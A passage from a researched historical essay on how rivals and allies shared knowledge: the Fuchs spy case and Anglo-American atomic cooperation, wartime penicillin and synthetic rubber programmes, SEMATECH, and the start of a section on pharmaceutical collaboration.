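Pooling staff also meant that each country relied on the other's security checks. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, and Peierls recruited him to the British project in 1941. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, found that he was cleared after Peierls vouched for him, despite the concerns of MI5, the British security service. Officials put winning the war first and cleared many scientists whose politics would have disqualified them in peacetime.

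The Americans did not repeat the check. According to the FBI, the British assured Groves that their security service had cleared every member of the Mission, and his organisation never asked for an investigation of Fuchs or any other member. The FBI could not easily step in, because it had agreed in April 1943 to leave investigations of the project's staff to the War Department unless military intelligence asked for help.

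The Americans had reasons to accept an ally's word. The two governments had only just ended a long quarrel, and vetting Chadwick's staff again would have signalled that the Americans did not trust the British. The arrangement was also reciprocal. When the FBI asked about it in 1950, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over from Groves, replied that his agency accepted British clearances "just as they accept ours". The commission had done so in November 1947, when it approved Fuchs for another visit about two weeks after the British asked.

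The FBI had its own reputation to protect. *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, a February 1950 news report, says that, according to a senator, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had testified that the project did not notify him about Fuchs at the time. But the FBI's own summary of the case shows that the project gave it Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the FBI asked who the British were.

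The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* shows that Fuchs told his interrogators he had at first meant only to let the Russians know that work on the bomb was going on. Harry Gold, his American courier, later described five meetings at which Fuchs gave him information: two in New York in 1944, one in Massachusetts early in 1945 and two in Santa Fe, near Los Alamos, that June and September. In June, weeks before the test, Fuchs handed over a description of the plutonium bomb. Common estimates are that he saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

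Compartmentalisation did little to limit the damage, because Fuchs needed much of this information for his job. In New York he often met Karl Cohen, who told the FBI he had considered himself Fuchs's American counterpart. At Los Alamos Fuchs worked under Peierls on implosion, and Bethe considered him one of the best theorists in the division. The laboratory had placed the British where their expertise was most useful, which was also where a spy could learn the most.

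American codebreakers exposed Fuchs four years after the war. Analysts reading Soviet messages from 1944 found a source with the cover name REST. In August 1949 the FBI obtained a copy of a report that REST had passed on, and Fuchs was its author. Other clues were already in separate files. His name was in a notebook found in a Canadian spy case and on a list of communists in a captured German document. MI5 had watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing, as he had stopped meeting his Soviet contacts for a time.

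The two countries had no agreed way to investigate a leak together. An FBI agent flew to London in February 1950 and left in March without seeing Fuchs. British officials said the law barred the interview until the time for an appeal had passed. The head of MI5 also argued that a new interrogator might damage the trust MI5's own interrogator had built with Fuchs. The FBI complained that the delay was hampering its search for the American courier. It began questioning Fuchs on 20 May, and he identified the courier, Gold, from photographs.

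By then Fuchs had pleaded guilty and begun a 14-year sentence. The US Congress's atomic energy committee, in a report that Time's *SPIES* quoted in 1951, judged that he had done "greater damage than any other spy" in history. MI5 tapped the telephone of his colleague Peierls and watched several of Fuchs's closest associates for years. Britain introduced much more intrusive vetting for atomic work, partly to reassure the Americans.

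### How the partnership ended

Churchill tried to supply the peacetime plan that the Quebec Agreement lacked. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt signed a short note, or aide-mémoire, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Under it, full collaboration for "military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. The version in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also called for enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who was advising Los Alamos, where Fuchs had started work in August.

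The note was a private promise between Roosevelt and Churchill. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, apparently because somebody had filed theirs with papers about naval guns. Stimson had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent a photograph of it with his message, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. According to Arneson's State Department paper, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee argued that Britain had given up building its own plants during the war for the joint effort and was now entitled to help in building them. Truman replied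 that he had promised to share only basic science. His reading had some support, because a longer memorandum that Groves and Anderson signed at the time of the statement limited full cooperation to basic research.

American officials also objected that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, and that the publicity might upset talks there on international control of atomic energy. They worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

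Congress then settled most of the matter by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the transfer of restricted atomic information to any other country. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The wartime agreements were still secret, so most members voted without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. While Congress was considering the bill, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. His confession must have strengthened the case for secrecy. Fuchs's arrest came too late to cause the break, but it gave opponents of renewed sharing a strong argument.

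British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access even to reports they had written themselves (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

Historians disagree about how sharp a break the Act was. In the usual account, it was the moment the United States abandoned its partner. Lee discusses a newer view that the Act merely turned existing policy into law, since the Americans had restricted information about plants all along. The newer view is persuasive for plutonium production but fits bomb design less well, because British scientists had worked on design inside American groups and, after the Act, could not read their own papers.

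Britain did have uranium ore to bargain with. In July 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to divide new ore equally, and Britain's share piled up unused while the American plants ran short. In January 1948 Britain accepted a deal that gave the United States most of the ore. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine limited areas. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's veto over the use of the bomb.

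### What Britain kept

The British kept what they had learned after the Act closed American files to them. French had taken notes at Los Alamos on a course on neutrons by the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) traces how French turned them into a finished text in England in 1947, the year the Act took effect. Lee notes that every member of the Mission went on to a senior scientific post. Penney led the British bomb programme, which a small group of ministers approved in January 1947.

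That programme took nearly six years to reach its first test, off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. The gaps in British knowledge matched the areas Groves had closed to them. The British had important gaps in plutonium metallurgy and needed considerable work to produce the explosive material and make components accurately enough. They knew much more about bomb physics, which the Americans had let them work on.

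The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain. The Soviet programme had Fuchs's information but no staff who had worked at Los Alamos, while Britain had such staff but had lost access to the documents. The Soviet programme was also far larger, so the comparison cannot show whether documents or experienced staff mattered more.

Cooperation returned in stages as Britain showed what it could do alone. Congress loosened the law in 1954 for countries that had made significant advances of their own. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and in July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to share weapons information again. Lee suggests that once Britain had its own weapons, the Americans wanted as much control as possible over how it might use them. According to Fakley, when designers from the two countries compared their work, they found they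 had developed remarkably similar weapons technology during the eleven years apart.

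## Did rival drug companies share what they knew about penicillin?

American drug companies shared some of what they knew about penicillin during the Second World War, but less, and later, than the usual story of wartime teamwork suggests. Most of the knowledge that reached all of them came from a government laboratory. The companies worked on two programmes at once, which popular accounts often treat as one. One made penicillin from mould by fermentation and supplied the Allied armies. The other tried to synthesise it from simpler chemicals and had no usable method when the war ended.

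### From Oxford to Peoria

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, but he could not extract the active substance, penicillin. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain, Norman Heatley and their colleagues at Oxford extracted it, and in early 1941 they gave it to their first patients. They grew the mould on the surface of a broth in shallow vessels, including bedpans. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, puts the early yield at a million units from about 210 litres of broth, which is less than one day's treatment at the doses doctors later recommended.

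British chemical firms were busy with war work, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States in July 1941 with samples of the mould. Oxford had not patented its methods, and the two men explained them to anyone who might help. The Department of Agriculture's expert on moulds sent them to the department's new laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where Heatley stayed to work.

The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes three improvements the laboratory made. Andrew Moyer found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, raised the yield tenfold. Robert Coghill, who ran the fermentation work, wanted to grow the mould throughout large stirred tanks instead of only on the surface. Florey's mould produced almost no penicillin that way, so Kenneth Raper's staff searched for a better strain. The best one came from a mouldy melon in a Peoria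 market, and researchers elsewhere improved it with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

The melon was a lucky find, but the Peoria chemists already had the skill to use it. *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* (Bud, 2011) shows that they had spent years growing moulds in liquid to make industrial acids, and had learned a good deal from German and Czech work. Pfizer, then a small chemical company in Brooklyn, had hired one of the department's chemists during the First World War and made acids in similar ways. The most useful know-how therefore existed in a public laboratory and at one company before any firm agreed to share anything.

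### What the companies told one another

The government worked with the drug companies through the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt created in June 1941 to organise civilian research for the war. Vannevar Bush directed the office, and A. N. Richards, an old friend of Florey's, led its Committee on Medical Research. In October 1941 Richards brought together research directors from Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle.

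The companies committed themselves at a second meeting, ten days after Pearl Harbor, when Coghill reported the results with corn-steep liquor. George Merck, who had doubted that anyone could make enough penicillin by fermentation, now said that if his own laboratory confirmed the results, industry would make the kilogram that Florey wanted for trials. Florey eventually received five grams, according to Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 22. 'America First'*.

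Accounts differ on what the four firms promised. Costello says they agreed to give their results to the committee, which would circulate them to the other firms. The American Chemical Society says each firm would work independently and keep the committee informed, and the committee could share a firm's information only with that firm's permission.

Later events fit the second version better. Merck and Squibb made their own agreement to exchange findings in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them that September. But on 14 August 1943 Richards told Bush that, of seven companies, only Merck and Squibb were sharing information under what he believed was a formal agreement. Pfizer shared "to some extent" with Merck and was still considering whether to share with Squibb. "Otherwise, there is no pooling," he wrote. Costello quotes this letter when discussing the synthesis of penicillin, so the companies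 may have been more open about growing the mould.

Heatley shared some knowledge in person. He spent several months at Merck from December 1941 and taught its staff the Oxford test for measuring a sample's strength, which soon became standard throughout the industry. By June 1942, the committee's programme had treated its first eleven American patients, all with penicillin from Merck. Among other firms, Squibb found an additive that stopped the tanks from foaming, and Lilly learned to make new types of penicillin by feeding the mould different chemicals.

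Pfizer had the most relevant experience but hesitated to use it. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* explains that Pfizer's managers feared penicillin would take capacity away from more profitable products. They eventually took the risk, bought a disused ice factory in the autumn of 1943 and opened the first large deep-tank plant there on 1 March 1944. Most other American producers had begun with shallow pans, but the largest of them switched to tanks when they learned that Pfizer's worked. Rivals can benefit just from learning that a method works at full scale, because they then know where to invest, even if they must still learn to run the equipment.

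### The War Production Board widens the circle

In 1943 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials to American industry, took charge of increasing penicillin output. It considered more than 175 companies and chose 21, looking for trained staff and experience with fermentation and biological products. These firms got top priority for construction materials and equipment, and in return the board decided where all their penicillin went.

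Albert Elder, who ran the programme, also asked the firms to share their scientific and manufacturing know-how with one another. He reasoned that one producer might find an improvement large enough to meet the whole need quickly if every plant used it. The board also passed on what government researchers had learned. *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren't a barrier to scaling-up* (Garrison, 2021) reports that Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything, although the main techniques and the best strains reached all the producers.

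These three companies had been exchanging findings since 1942. They were willing to trade with one another because each had something to offer, but they had less to gain from helping firms that were only starting.

Some information also went abroad. In March and April 1943 two visitors, Boon and Hawes, toured American producers, including Merck, Pfizer, Lilly and Lederle. Their *Report on Penicillin Research and Production* (1943), which describes what they learned about manufacturing, is in the archive of the Wellcome Foundation, a British drug company.

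### How officials dealt with competition law

Company executives warned Florey in 1941 that American competition law would hinder efficient production. According to the University of Oxford, the head of a federal agency, apparently Richards, promised them that the government would waive the rules so they could share information without fear of prosecution.

Formal protection came much later, though accounts differ on the date. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) describes both views. The Federal Trade Commission dated it to 7 December 1943, when the chairman of the War Production Board signed a proposal for the companies and the government to collaborate. A later history argues that the companies remained liable in principle until 21 June 1944, but adds that the law never seriously threatened the work. By either date, Merck and Squibb had already been sharing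 for more than a year and a half. An official's word was evidently enough for them, though more cautious firms may have wanted written protection.

### The race to make penicillin without mould

Many chemists expected synthesis to overtake fermentation. Merck had seen synthetic vitamin B replace the natural extract, and feared that synthetic penicillin would make its fermentation tanks worthless. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, find that Richards's committee also at first considered synthesis the likelier route to large-scale production.

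Synthesis might also give a company patents on both the method and the product, whereas nobody could patent natural penicillin itself. Each company therefore had a strong reason to keep its chemistry secret, and in 1943 most of them did.

Late that year the Office of Scientific Research and Development made sharing a condition of taking part. Nine companies signed contracts, including Merck, Squibb, Pfizer, Lilly and Abbott. Each would report all its findings to the office, which would pass them to the other contractors. If an invention drew on this exchange, the office could decide which contributor would get the patent. It could also make the owner license other firms for a reasonable royalty. The government would get free use of the patents for national defence.

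The companies had little choice. The War Production Board could refuse materials to a firm that stayed out, and the office offered contractors findings from universities and from Britain. But Swann found that several companies had proposed terms very similar to the final ones. They also paid for the research themselves, although the government had offered to cover it, and Costello suspects they did so to strengthen their claim to any patents.

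British and American chemists also exchanged reports. British groups sent theirs to a committee of the Medical Research Council, the government's medical research body, and American groups reported to Richards's committee. Access to other people's findings did not always help. Penicillin contains sulphur, but the Oxford group left it out of its formulas even though one of its own tests had indicated its presence. Swann suggests that the Oxford chemists, like those at Squibb, may have trusted earlier publications that had ruled sulphur out.

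The two governments worried that whoever found a way to synthesise penicillin would control the drug. The British ambassador in Washington warned that a patent owner might "levy extortionate tribute" on it. One proposal was for a national trust to hold every penicillin patent. Garrison describes the tiered licences that officials negotiated instead. Both governments and Merck would have free use of all the relevant patents for any purpose. Companies that had contributed less would get narrower rights, in some cases only to publicly held patents. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* dates the final agreement to after the war. Nobody ever used it, because no company had a commercial method of synthesis to license.

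Chemists established the structure of penicillin in 1945, so the programme produced good science. But Costello argues that it also delayed the drug, because the hope of patents drew companies away from fermentation. He points out that two and a half years passed between the December 1941 meeting and the first limited sales to civilian hospitals. Patents probably made the companies more secretive and interested in synthesis. But officials had also backed synthesis, and fermentation needed better strains and new factories before it could supply an army. It is hard to say how much sooner the drug would have arrived if the companies had ignored synthesis.

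### What made output rise so fast?

According to the American Chemical Society, US penicillin production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The price per 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to about 30 cents by 1947 and less than ten cents by 1949.

Much of the rise in output came from getting more penicillin out of each litre. By 1945 a million units took only half a litre of broth, compared with about 210 litres in the early years. This roughly 400-fold improvement is larger than the whole increase in output between 1943 and 1945. Some of it came before 1943, so it cannot explain the entire increase, but it must account for a large part. The gains came mainly from corn-steep liquor, better strains and deep tanks, all of which owed a great deal to Peoria. The companies shared this knowledge in the sense that they all used it,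 but none had to give up a secret for the others to have it.

Companies paid for most of the plants. Swann cites a count of 19 firms, of which 13 built at their own expense, four relied entirely on government money and two used both. The University of Oxford estimates the total investment in 14 factories at nearly $30 million. These figures understate the government's part. The government also let firms write off some construction costs quickly for tax purposes, and without its priority ratings they would have struggled to get equipment. The armed forces wanted every unit the companies could make, so firms ran little risk of building a plant and finding no buyer.

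The timing also suggests that private agreements were not enough to raise output much. Merck and Squibb had been exchanging findings since early 1942, but output remained tiny in 1943. It rose sharply once the board's programme was under way and deep tanks were coming into use. This evidence is weak, because new plants take time to build and some of the growth in 1944 must have come from earlier work.

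British scientists had done the original research, and British firms had some access to American methods, yet in 1944 the United States made 40 times as much penicillin as Britain. British producers were short of materials, so at first Glaxo grew the mould in milk churns and the Royal Navy used empty gin bottles. British producers also had little practical experience of growing it in deep tanks, so Britain's low output may reflect a lack of know-how as well as equipment.

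Researchers in the occupied Netherlands had no access to Allied knowledge or supplies. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that they developed their own production methods and put penicillin on the market in 1946. A capable group could evidently produce penicillin alone, though too late for the war. Pooled research and public support seem to have given the Allies the speed they needed.

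Public research, materials and demand therefore probably explain more of the rise in penicillin production than the secrets rivals shared. Sharing between companies helped most by spreading improvements, since 21 firms could use the same strains and slower firms could copy methods that had worked elsewhere.

### The wider medical programme

Penicillin was the best-known part of a much larger effort. Gross and Sampat collected records of all 590 of the Committee on Medical Research's research contracts to find out whether this short programme changed medicine after the war. The contracts covered subjects from malaria to the effects of high altitude and cost about $21 million at the time, or roughly $400 million in 2024 dollars.

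They used a standard list of medical terms to classify the contracts and 5.5 million scientific papers published from 1930 to 1970. They then compared how research grew in subjects the committee had supported and in subjects it had not. In supported subjects that had received little attention before the war, researchers published 50 to 100 per cent more papers a year than before it, and the increase lasted until at least 1970. Both basic and clinical research grew in these subjects, although the committee had wanted practical results. In subjects already well established, publication grew quickly during the war and then gradually fell back.

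A second comparison used a list of 1,010 drugs that companies introduced in the United States between 1940 and 1975. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies introduced significantly more new drugs of the types on which the committee had supported research. The companies that had held contracts also drew more on academic science, judging by the papers their patents cited.

Gross and Sampat tested whether the committee had simply chosen subjects that were about to grow anyway. Neglected subjects had shown little growth before 1940. The medical problems of the First World War, when there was no comparable programme, did not produce a similar surge. Allowing for later government funding did not change the main result. The checks are weakest for drugs, because research on the drug subjects the committee chose was already growing faster before the war.

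Costello had reached a less favourable conclusion about the synthesis programme. Seven companies in it held an average of 47 antibiotic patents from 1942 to 1956, while three companies outside it held an average of about 53. Three companies are too few to prove much, and Costello called the test crude. Gross and Sampat's evidence is far broader, but it measures the effect of the whole wartime programme, including money, management and clinical trials, so it cannot show what companies gained from sharing with one another. They point out that in natural penicillin the committee mostly coordinated the work and paid for little of the research, so this is probably the case where coordination mattered most.

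### Who profited after the war?

The sharing ended almost as soon as the emergency did. By 1946 the leading American producers were reluctant to discuss their methods, which they could now sell. Penicillin itself was a poor source of profit because nobody held a patent on the basic drug. Prices collapsed, and several firms that had started with shallow pans left the market. Companies turned to newer antibiotics that they could patent.

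British politicians and newspapers complained that Americans had taken a British discovery and were charging British firms to use it. The complaint was mostly wrong about the patents. Florey chose not to patent Oxford's production methods, and deep tanks would soon have made patents on them nearly worthless. The American patents covered later improvements. The Department of Agriculture licensed its patents for free to any qualified firm in the United States. Moyer tried to patent Peoria's methods overseas, but Merck contested this, and Bud finds that British firms paid Merck no royalties.

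In the decade to 1956, Glaxo paid Merck about half a million pounds, roughly 3 per cent of Glaxo's net profits, for unpatented knowledge of how to run deep fermentation. Britain had given away its discovery in 1941 and was now paying for the practical skill that others had built on it. Patent law could not have prevented this, because the skill lay in the experience of Merck's staff.

The British government nevertheless concentrated on patents. It changed the law so that inventors could patent a drug as well as the process for making it, and it set up the National Research Development Corporation to own and license inventions from public research. The *Daily Herald* announced the new body as "5 million to stop foreigners filching our ideas". The corporation later patented Oxford's work on cephalosporin, another family of antibiotics, and licensed it to companies around the world.

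## What do competitors hold back in a shared research programme?

Penicillin producers could cooperate without giving up many secrets, because much of what they needed came from a public laboratory. In two other American programmes, companies owned most of the knowledge and had to decide how much to share. One programme made synthetic rubber during the Second World War, after Japan cut off the natural supply. The other was SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987 because they feared losing their industry to Japan. In both, companies shared what they already had more readily than anything that might give them an advantage later.

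### Pooling the rubber patents

Japan's advance into Southeast Asia in the winter of 1941–42 cut the United States off from about nine-tenths of the world's natural rubber. The most suitable substitute for natural rubber in tyres was Buna S, which the German chemical company I.G. Farben had developed from butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights through research deals it had made with I.G. Farben since the 1920s. Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and US Rubber dominated American tyre making. The government needed knowledge from both the oil and tyre industries.

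Standard and the four tyre companies agreed to share patents and technical information on 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor. *Time* largely credited nudges from the Justice Department. Industry and government agreed on a common recipe on 26 March 1942, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide. The tyre companies then built and ran government-owned plants that used the recipe.

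In July the four tyre companies went further and agreed to share what they knew about compounding, the mixing of raw rubber with other ingredients. This was a real concession. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee, gives compounding formulas as an example of knowledge that companies could not patent and therefore kept secret.

American plants increased their output of Buna S from 231 tonnes in 1941 to about 185,000 in 1943 and 731,000 in 1945, according to Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* (2003). Pooling helped because companies could start building without first negotiating over each patent. But the government also paid for the plants and covered the companies' costs, so pooling doesn't explain all of the growth. Output in 1943 was less than half of the 400,000 tons officials had promised, mainly for reasons other than secrecy.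 Solo blames poor planning and shortages of equipment and raw materials, many of which the makers of aviation fuel also needed.

### How the royalties discouraged sharing

The arrangements for butadiene worked less well. Several oil companies had competing ways of making it. The government paid each producer's manufacturing costs plus a fixed royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound, and left the companies to divide the royalties among themselves. A company that used its own process could keep the royalty, but if it switched to a rival's patented process, the rival could claim a share.

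Companies had agreed to make their processes available to each other, but they had a financial reason not to use a rival's. If a plant made 100 million pounds of butadiene a year and a rival's process would cut costs by one cent a pound, switching would save the government $1 million. The company running the plant would save nothing, because the government covered its costs, and it could lose up to $125,000 in royalties.

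Asking for information was also difficult. For butadiene and styrene, companies sent their data to a single technical adviser, who decided what to pass on. A company could request information only if it knew a rival held it, and it had to justify each request. The adviser was also expected to settle patent disputes and had two other part-time jobs. According to Solo, the large tyre companies exchanged information well enough through their own committee, while newcomers struggled to find out what they could ask for.

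The companies' worries also affected who else could join. In 1942 the Soviet Union, which had long experience of making synthetic rubber, offered to exchange information. The same adviser, Edward Weidlein, turned the offer down. He later explained that people in the industry were "a little dubious" and that an exchange might have made it harder to get their cooperation. A presidential committee criticised the decision, and an American mission went to Russia that December, but by then relations had soured and it was too late for a useful exchange.

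### Did pooling weaken the incentive to invent?

The economist Robert Solo argued, first in *Research and Development in the Synthetic Rubber Industry* (1954) and then in a Senate study, that the government's synthetic rubber programme weakened companies' incentive to invent. A company in the programme received the same royalty whether it invented anything or not, and it had to share whatever it did invent. The government had spent about $41 million on rubber research by 1952, but Solo found that the main advances after the war came from companies that had no government research contracts at the time.

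One advance was cold rubber, which is made at a lower temperature and lasts longer in tyre treads. Goodrich had nine prewar patents on a process for making it and put them all into the pool. When Solo asked why Goodrich had not developed cold rubber after the war, its researchers said candidly that they were not interested, because their government contract would have kept them from profiting. Phillips Petroleum, which had no such contract, developed it after reading reports of German work.

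The other was oil-extended rubber, in which cheap oil replaces some of the more expensive ingredients. Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, had promising laboratory results, but his managers did not want to pursue them, so he took the idea to General Tire. General Tire ran a government plant but would have had to reveal the method if it had developed it there, so it worked with a Canadian firm instead. The government then paid another tyre maker to develop a competing version. Neither General Tire nor Phillips profited from its invention, which is unlikely to have encouraged other companies to try.

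The most suspicious case is synthetic "natural" rubber, a close copy of the natural material that heavy truck and aircraft tyres still needed. The government's research programme aimed mainly to replace natural rubber in those tyres, but never succeeded. About six months after the government sold its plants in 1955, Goodyear, Goodrich and Firestone, which had all held government research contracts, each announced success. The government sued Goodrich, arguing that the company's contract required it to share the results of any research in the field, whoever had paid for it.

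Streb supports Solo by comparing the United States with Germany. I.G. Farben kept its patents, and by the end of the war it had developed methods for making cold and oil-extended rubber and had identified the kind of molecule that could replace natural rubber. American companies brought all three to market within about a decade, so they did not lack technical skill. Streb concludes that the sharing rules had led them to hold back.

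This comparison is weaker than it looks. I.G. Farben resumed its rubber research in 1926 and reached mass production four years before the Americans, so it would probably have been ahead under any patent rules. The American companies worked under contracts that repaid all their costs, so they would have had little reason to improve even without a pool. They also decided against cold rubber during the war partly because refrigeration machinery was scarce and tyre makers did not want to change their methods during a crisis.

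The Goodrich researchers' account to Solo is better evidence, since they gave the reason themselves. But they were describing the years after the war, when the danger had passed and the companies were preparing to compete for the plants. During the war the main task was to make a known product quickly, and pooling suited that well. In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, a history of the research from 1942 to 1956, Morris (2017) also judges the programme a failure and concludes that vigorous competition does more for innovation.

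Even during the war, the pool did not make all the plants equally good. Streb points out that companies kept making small improvements to the recipe and the process. These improvements depended on the tacit knowledge of particular employees, and other companies could not copy them unless those employees came to teach them how.

### Japan's joint chip laboratory

Japanese chip makers pooled some of their research a decade before the Americans. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba took part in a government-backed project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), or putting far more circuits on each chip. The five companies and a government laboratory sent researchers to work together in a joint laboratory, according to *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, a page from a Japanese semiconductor museum. The joint laboratory concentrated on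 problems common to all five companies, such as how to draw finer circuits, while each company designed its own chips separately.

The project became a subject of trade disputes with the United States, and the museum calls it highly successful. Its success was hard to repeat, and any lead it gave Japan's chip makers did not last. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, recounts that when the chip makers slumped in the 1990s, officials launched an "armada" of projects modelled on the first one.

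### SEMATECH moves to equipment

Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in August 1987 to improve how they made chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department, which worried about depending on foreign chips, paid almost half.

SEMATECH's members risked losing sales and perhaps whole businesses, but no single disaster would have struck them all, and each had other ways to protect itself. The rules even let them form joint ventures with foreign companies. The case therefore cannot show how much rivals would share if they feared a catastrophe, but it is a useful guide to what they hold back when mainly money is at stake. The rubber companies held back some of the same things even in wartime.

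SEMATECH originally aimed to develop processes for making more advanced chips, which was awkward for companies that competed on their processes. Chip makers can buy similar equipment from the same suppliers, so much of a company's advantage lies in how it runs that equipment and how many working chips it gets from each batch. A member that explained its process would have given this advantage away, but better equipment would help every member without revealing how any of them ran a factory.

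SEMATECH soon shifted its work toward equipment makers. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with them in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. The change avoided the problem of secrecy, but LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned process development to give cash to suppliers.

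It also made free-riding harder to prevent. Free-riding means benefiting from joint work without paying for it. To limit free-riding among its members, SEMATECH charged each one 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. To stop outsiders from benefiting, it at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Non-members objected strongly, as did suppliers, who wanted as many customers as possible. SEMATECH dropped the ban in late 1991, though members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

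### The people the companies sent

About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were employees of member companies who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years. Each company therefore had to decide whether it could spare its best engineers. Some smaller firms, such as Cypress Semiconductor, stayed out partly because they could not spare them. Small companies also paid a larger share of their sales in dues than the largest ones, which paid less than 1 per cent because dues were capped at $15 million.

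The new arrivals joined a confused organisation. In *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) used observation, interviews and archives to study how rivals learned to work together there. They found disorder and ambiguity early on, followed by the growth of what they call a "moral community", in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting a specific return straight away. The departures of 1992 and 1993 show that this willingness had limits.

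Sending staff to SEMATECH helped member companies learn its technology. In a government survey, several of their executives reported that the technology spread most easily through personal contact. But staff could also learn about rival companies from each other, so each company had to trust the engineers it sent to know what not to discuss.

### Did members save money?

Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH committed its members to research that benefits the whole industry, which should have raised their total research spending, or spared them from duplicating each other's work, which should have lowered it.

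They used financial records for 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales. They allowed for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide conditions each year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales, including dues. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, which reduced the industry's research spending by about 9 per cent. This fits the second explanation.

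A simple version of their model shows why joining could save members money even if rivals kept their best work to themselves. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 per cent of their sales and the government matches the total. The joint budget then equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. If each dollar of joint research replaces θ dollars of a member's own, the member can cut its own research by 28θ per cent of sales and save 28θ − 1 per cent after paying its dues. A saving of 1.4 per cent therefore means that each joint dollar replaced only about nine cents of a member's own research (θ ≈ 0.09). Without the government's half, the saving would shrink to about 0.2 per cent of sales.

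The estimate has several weaknesses. The sample included only six of the 14 members. It was limited to companies whose main business was chips, so it left out IBM and AT&T. The method compares how members and non-members changed, so it would miss any effect SEMATECH had on both. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have been about to cut research anyway.

Members might have spent less because they did less useful research rather than because they became more efficient. Irwin and Klenow tried to check this by measuring productivity, but the results were too imprecise to be informative. They also asked all 14 current and former members, but only five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

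### Where rivals draw the line

Goodall, a SEMATECH executive, told the trade publication Silicon Semiconductor that such cooperation depends on knowing which work rivals can do together and which "has to remain competitive". In these cases, the easiest things to share were those that all the rivals bought from someone else. In the government survey, members said that ways to test equipment and design factories were among SEMATECH's most useful work. A company saves money when it learns which machine is unreliable, and its rivals lose nothing by telling it.

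Companies also shared existing patents fairly readily, especially when they might lose control of them anyway. Standard Oil granted the government a free licence to its Buna S patents in 1943, after the government had seized them as German property. Future inventions were much harder to pool, because nobody could predict their value or easily check whether a company was working on them in private.

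A frank opinion of a company's own methods was perhaps the hardest thing to get. The rubber programme relied on company engineers for advice on which process to use, and they disagreed along company lines. Solo found no case of Standard's engineers preferring the rival Houdry process, or of Sun Oil's engineers preferring Standard's. The engineers may well have been sincere, since they knew their own company's process best. But the government agency in charge had almost no technical staff of its own, so it had nobody to tell it who was right.

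## What did drug companies pool during the COVID-19 pandemic?

Drug companies pooled clinical trials and some factories during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the makers of the leading vaccines did not pool their research with one another. Many of the same companies had set similar limits on sharing during an earlier epidemic. In April 1993, 15 American and European companies formed the Inter-Company Collaboration for AIDS Drug Development (ICC), through which they shared little beyond compounds and data from early clinical testing.

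### The AIDS collaboration of 1993

The companies joined because none of them could control HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, with only its own drug. AZT, the first licensed treatment, stopped working in about a year as the virus became resistant. Doctors were starting to combine drugs, and the best combination might well include products from two or three rivals. Hunt reports in *Drugs firms unite to find Aids cure* that Merck, which began the talks, thought the collaboration had become feasible only in the past year. By then companies expected resistance and had many more compounds to combine.

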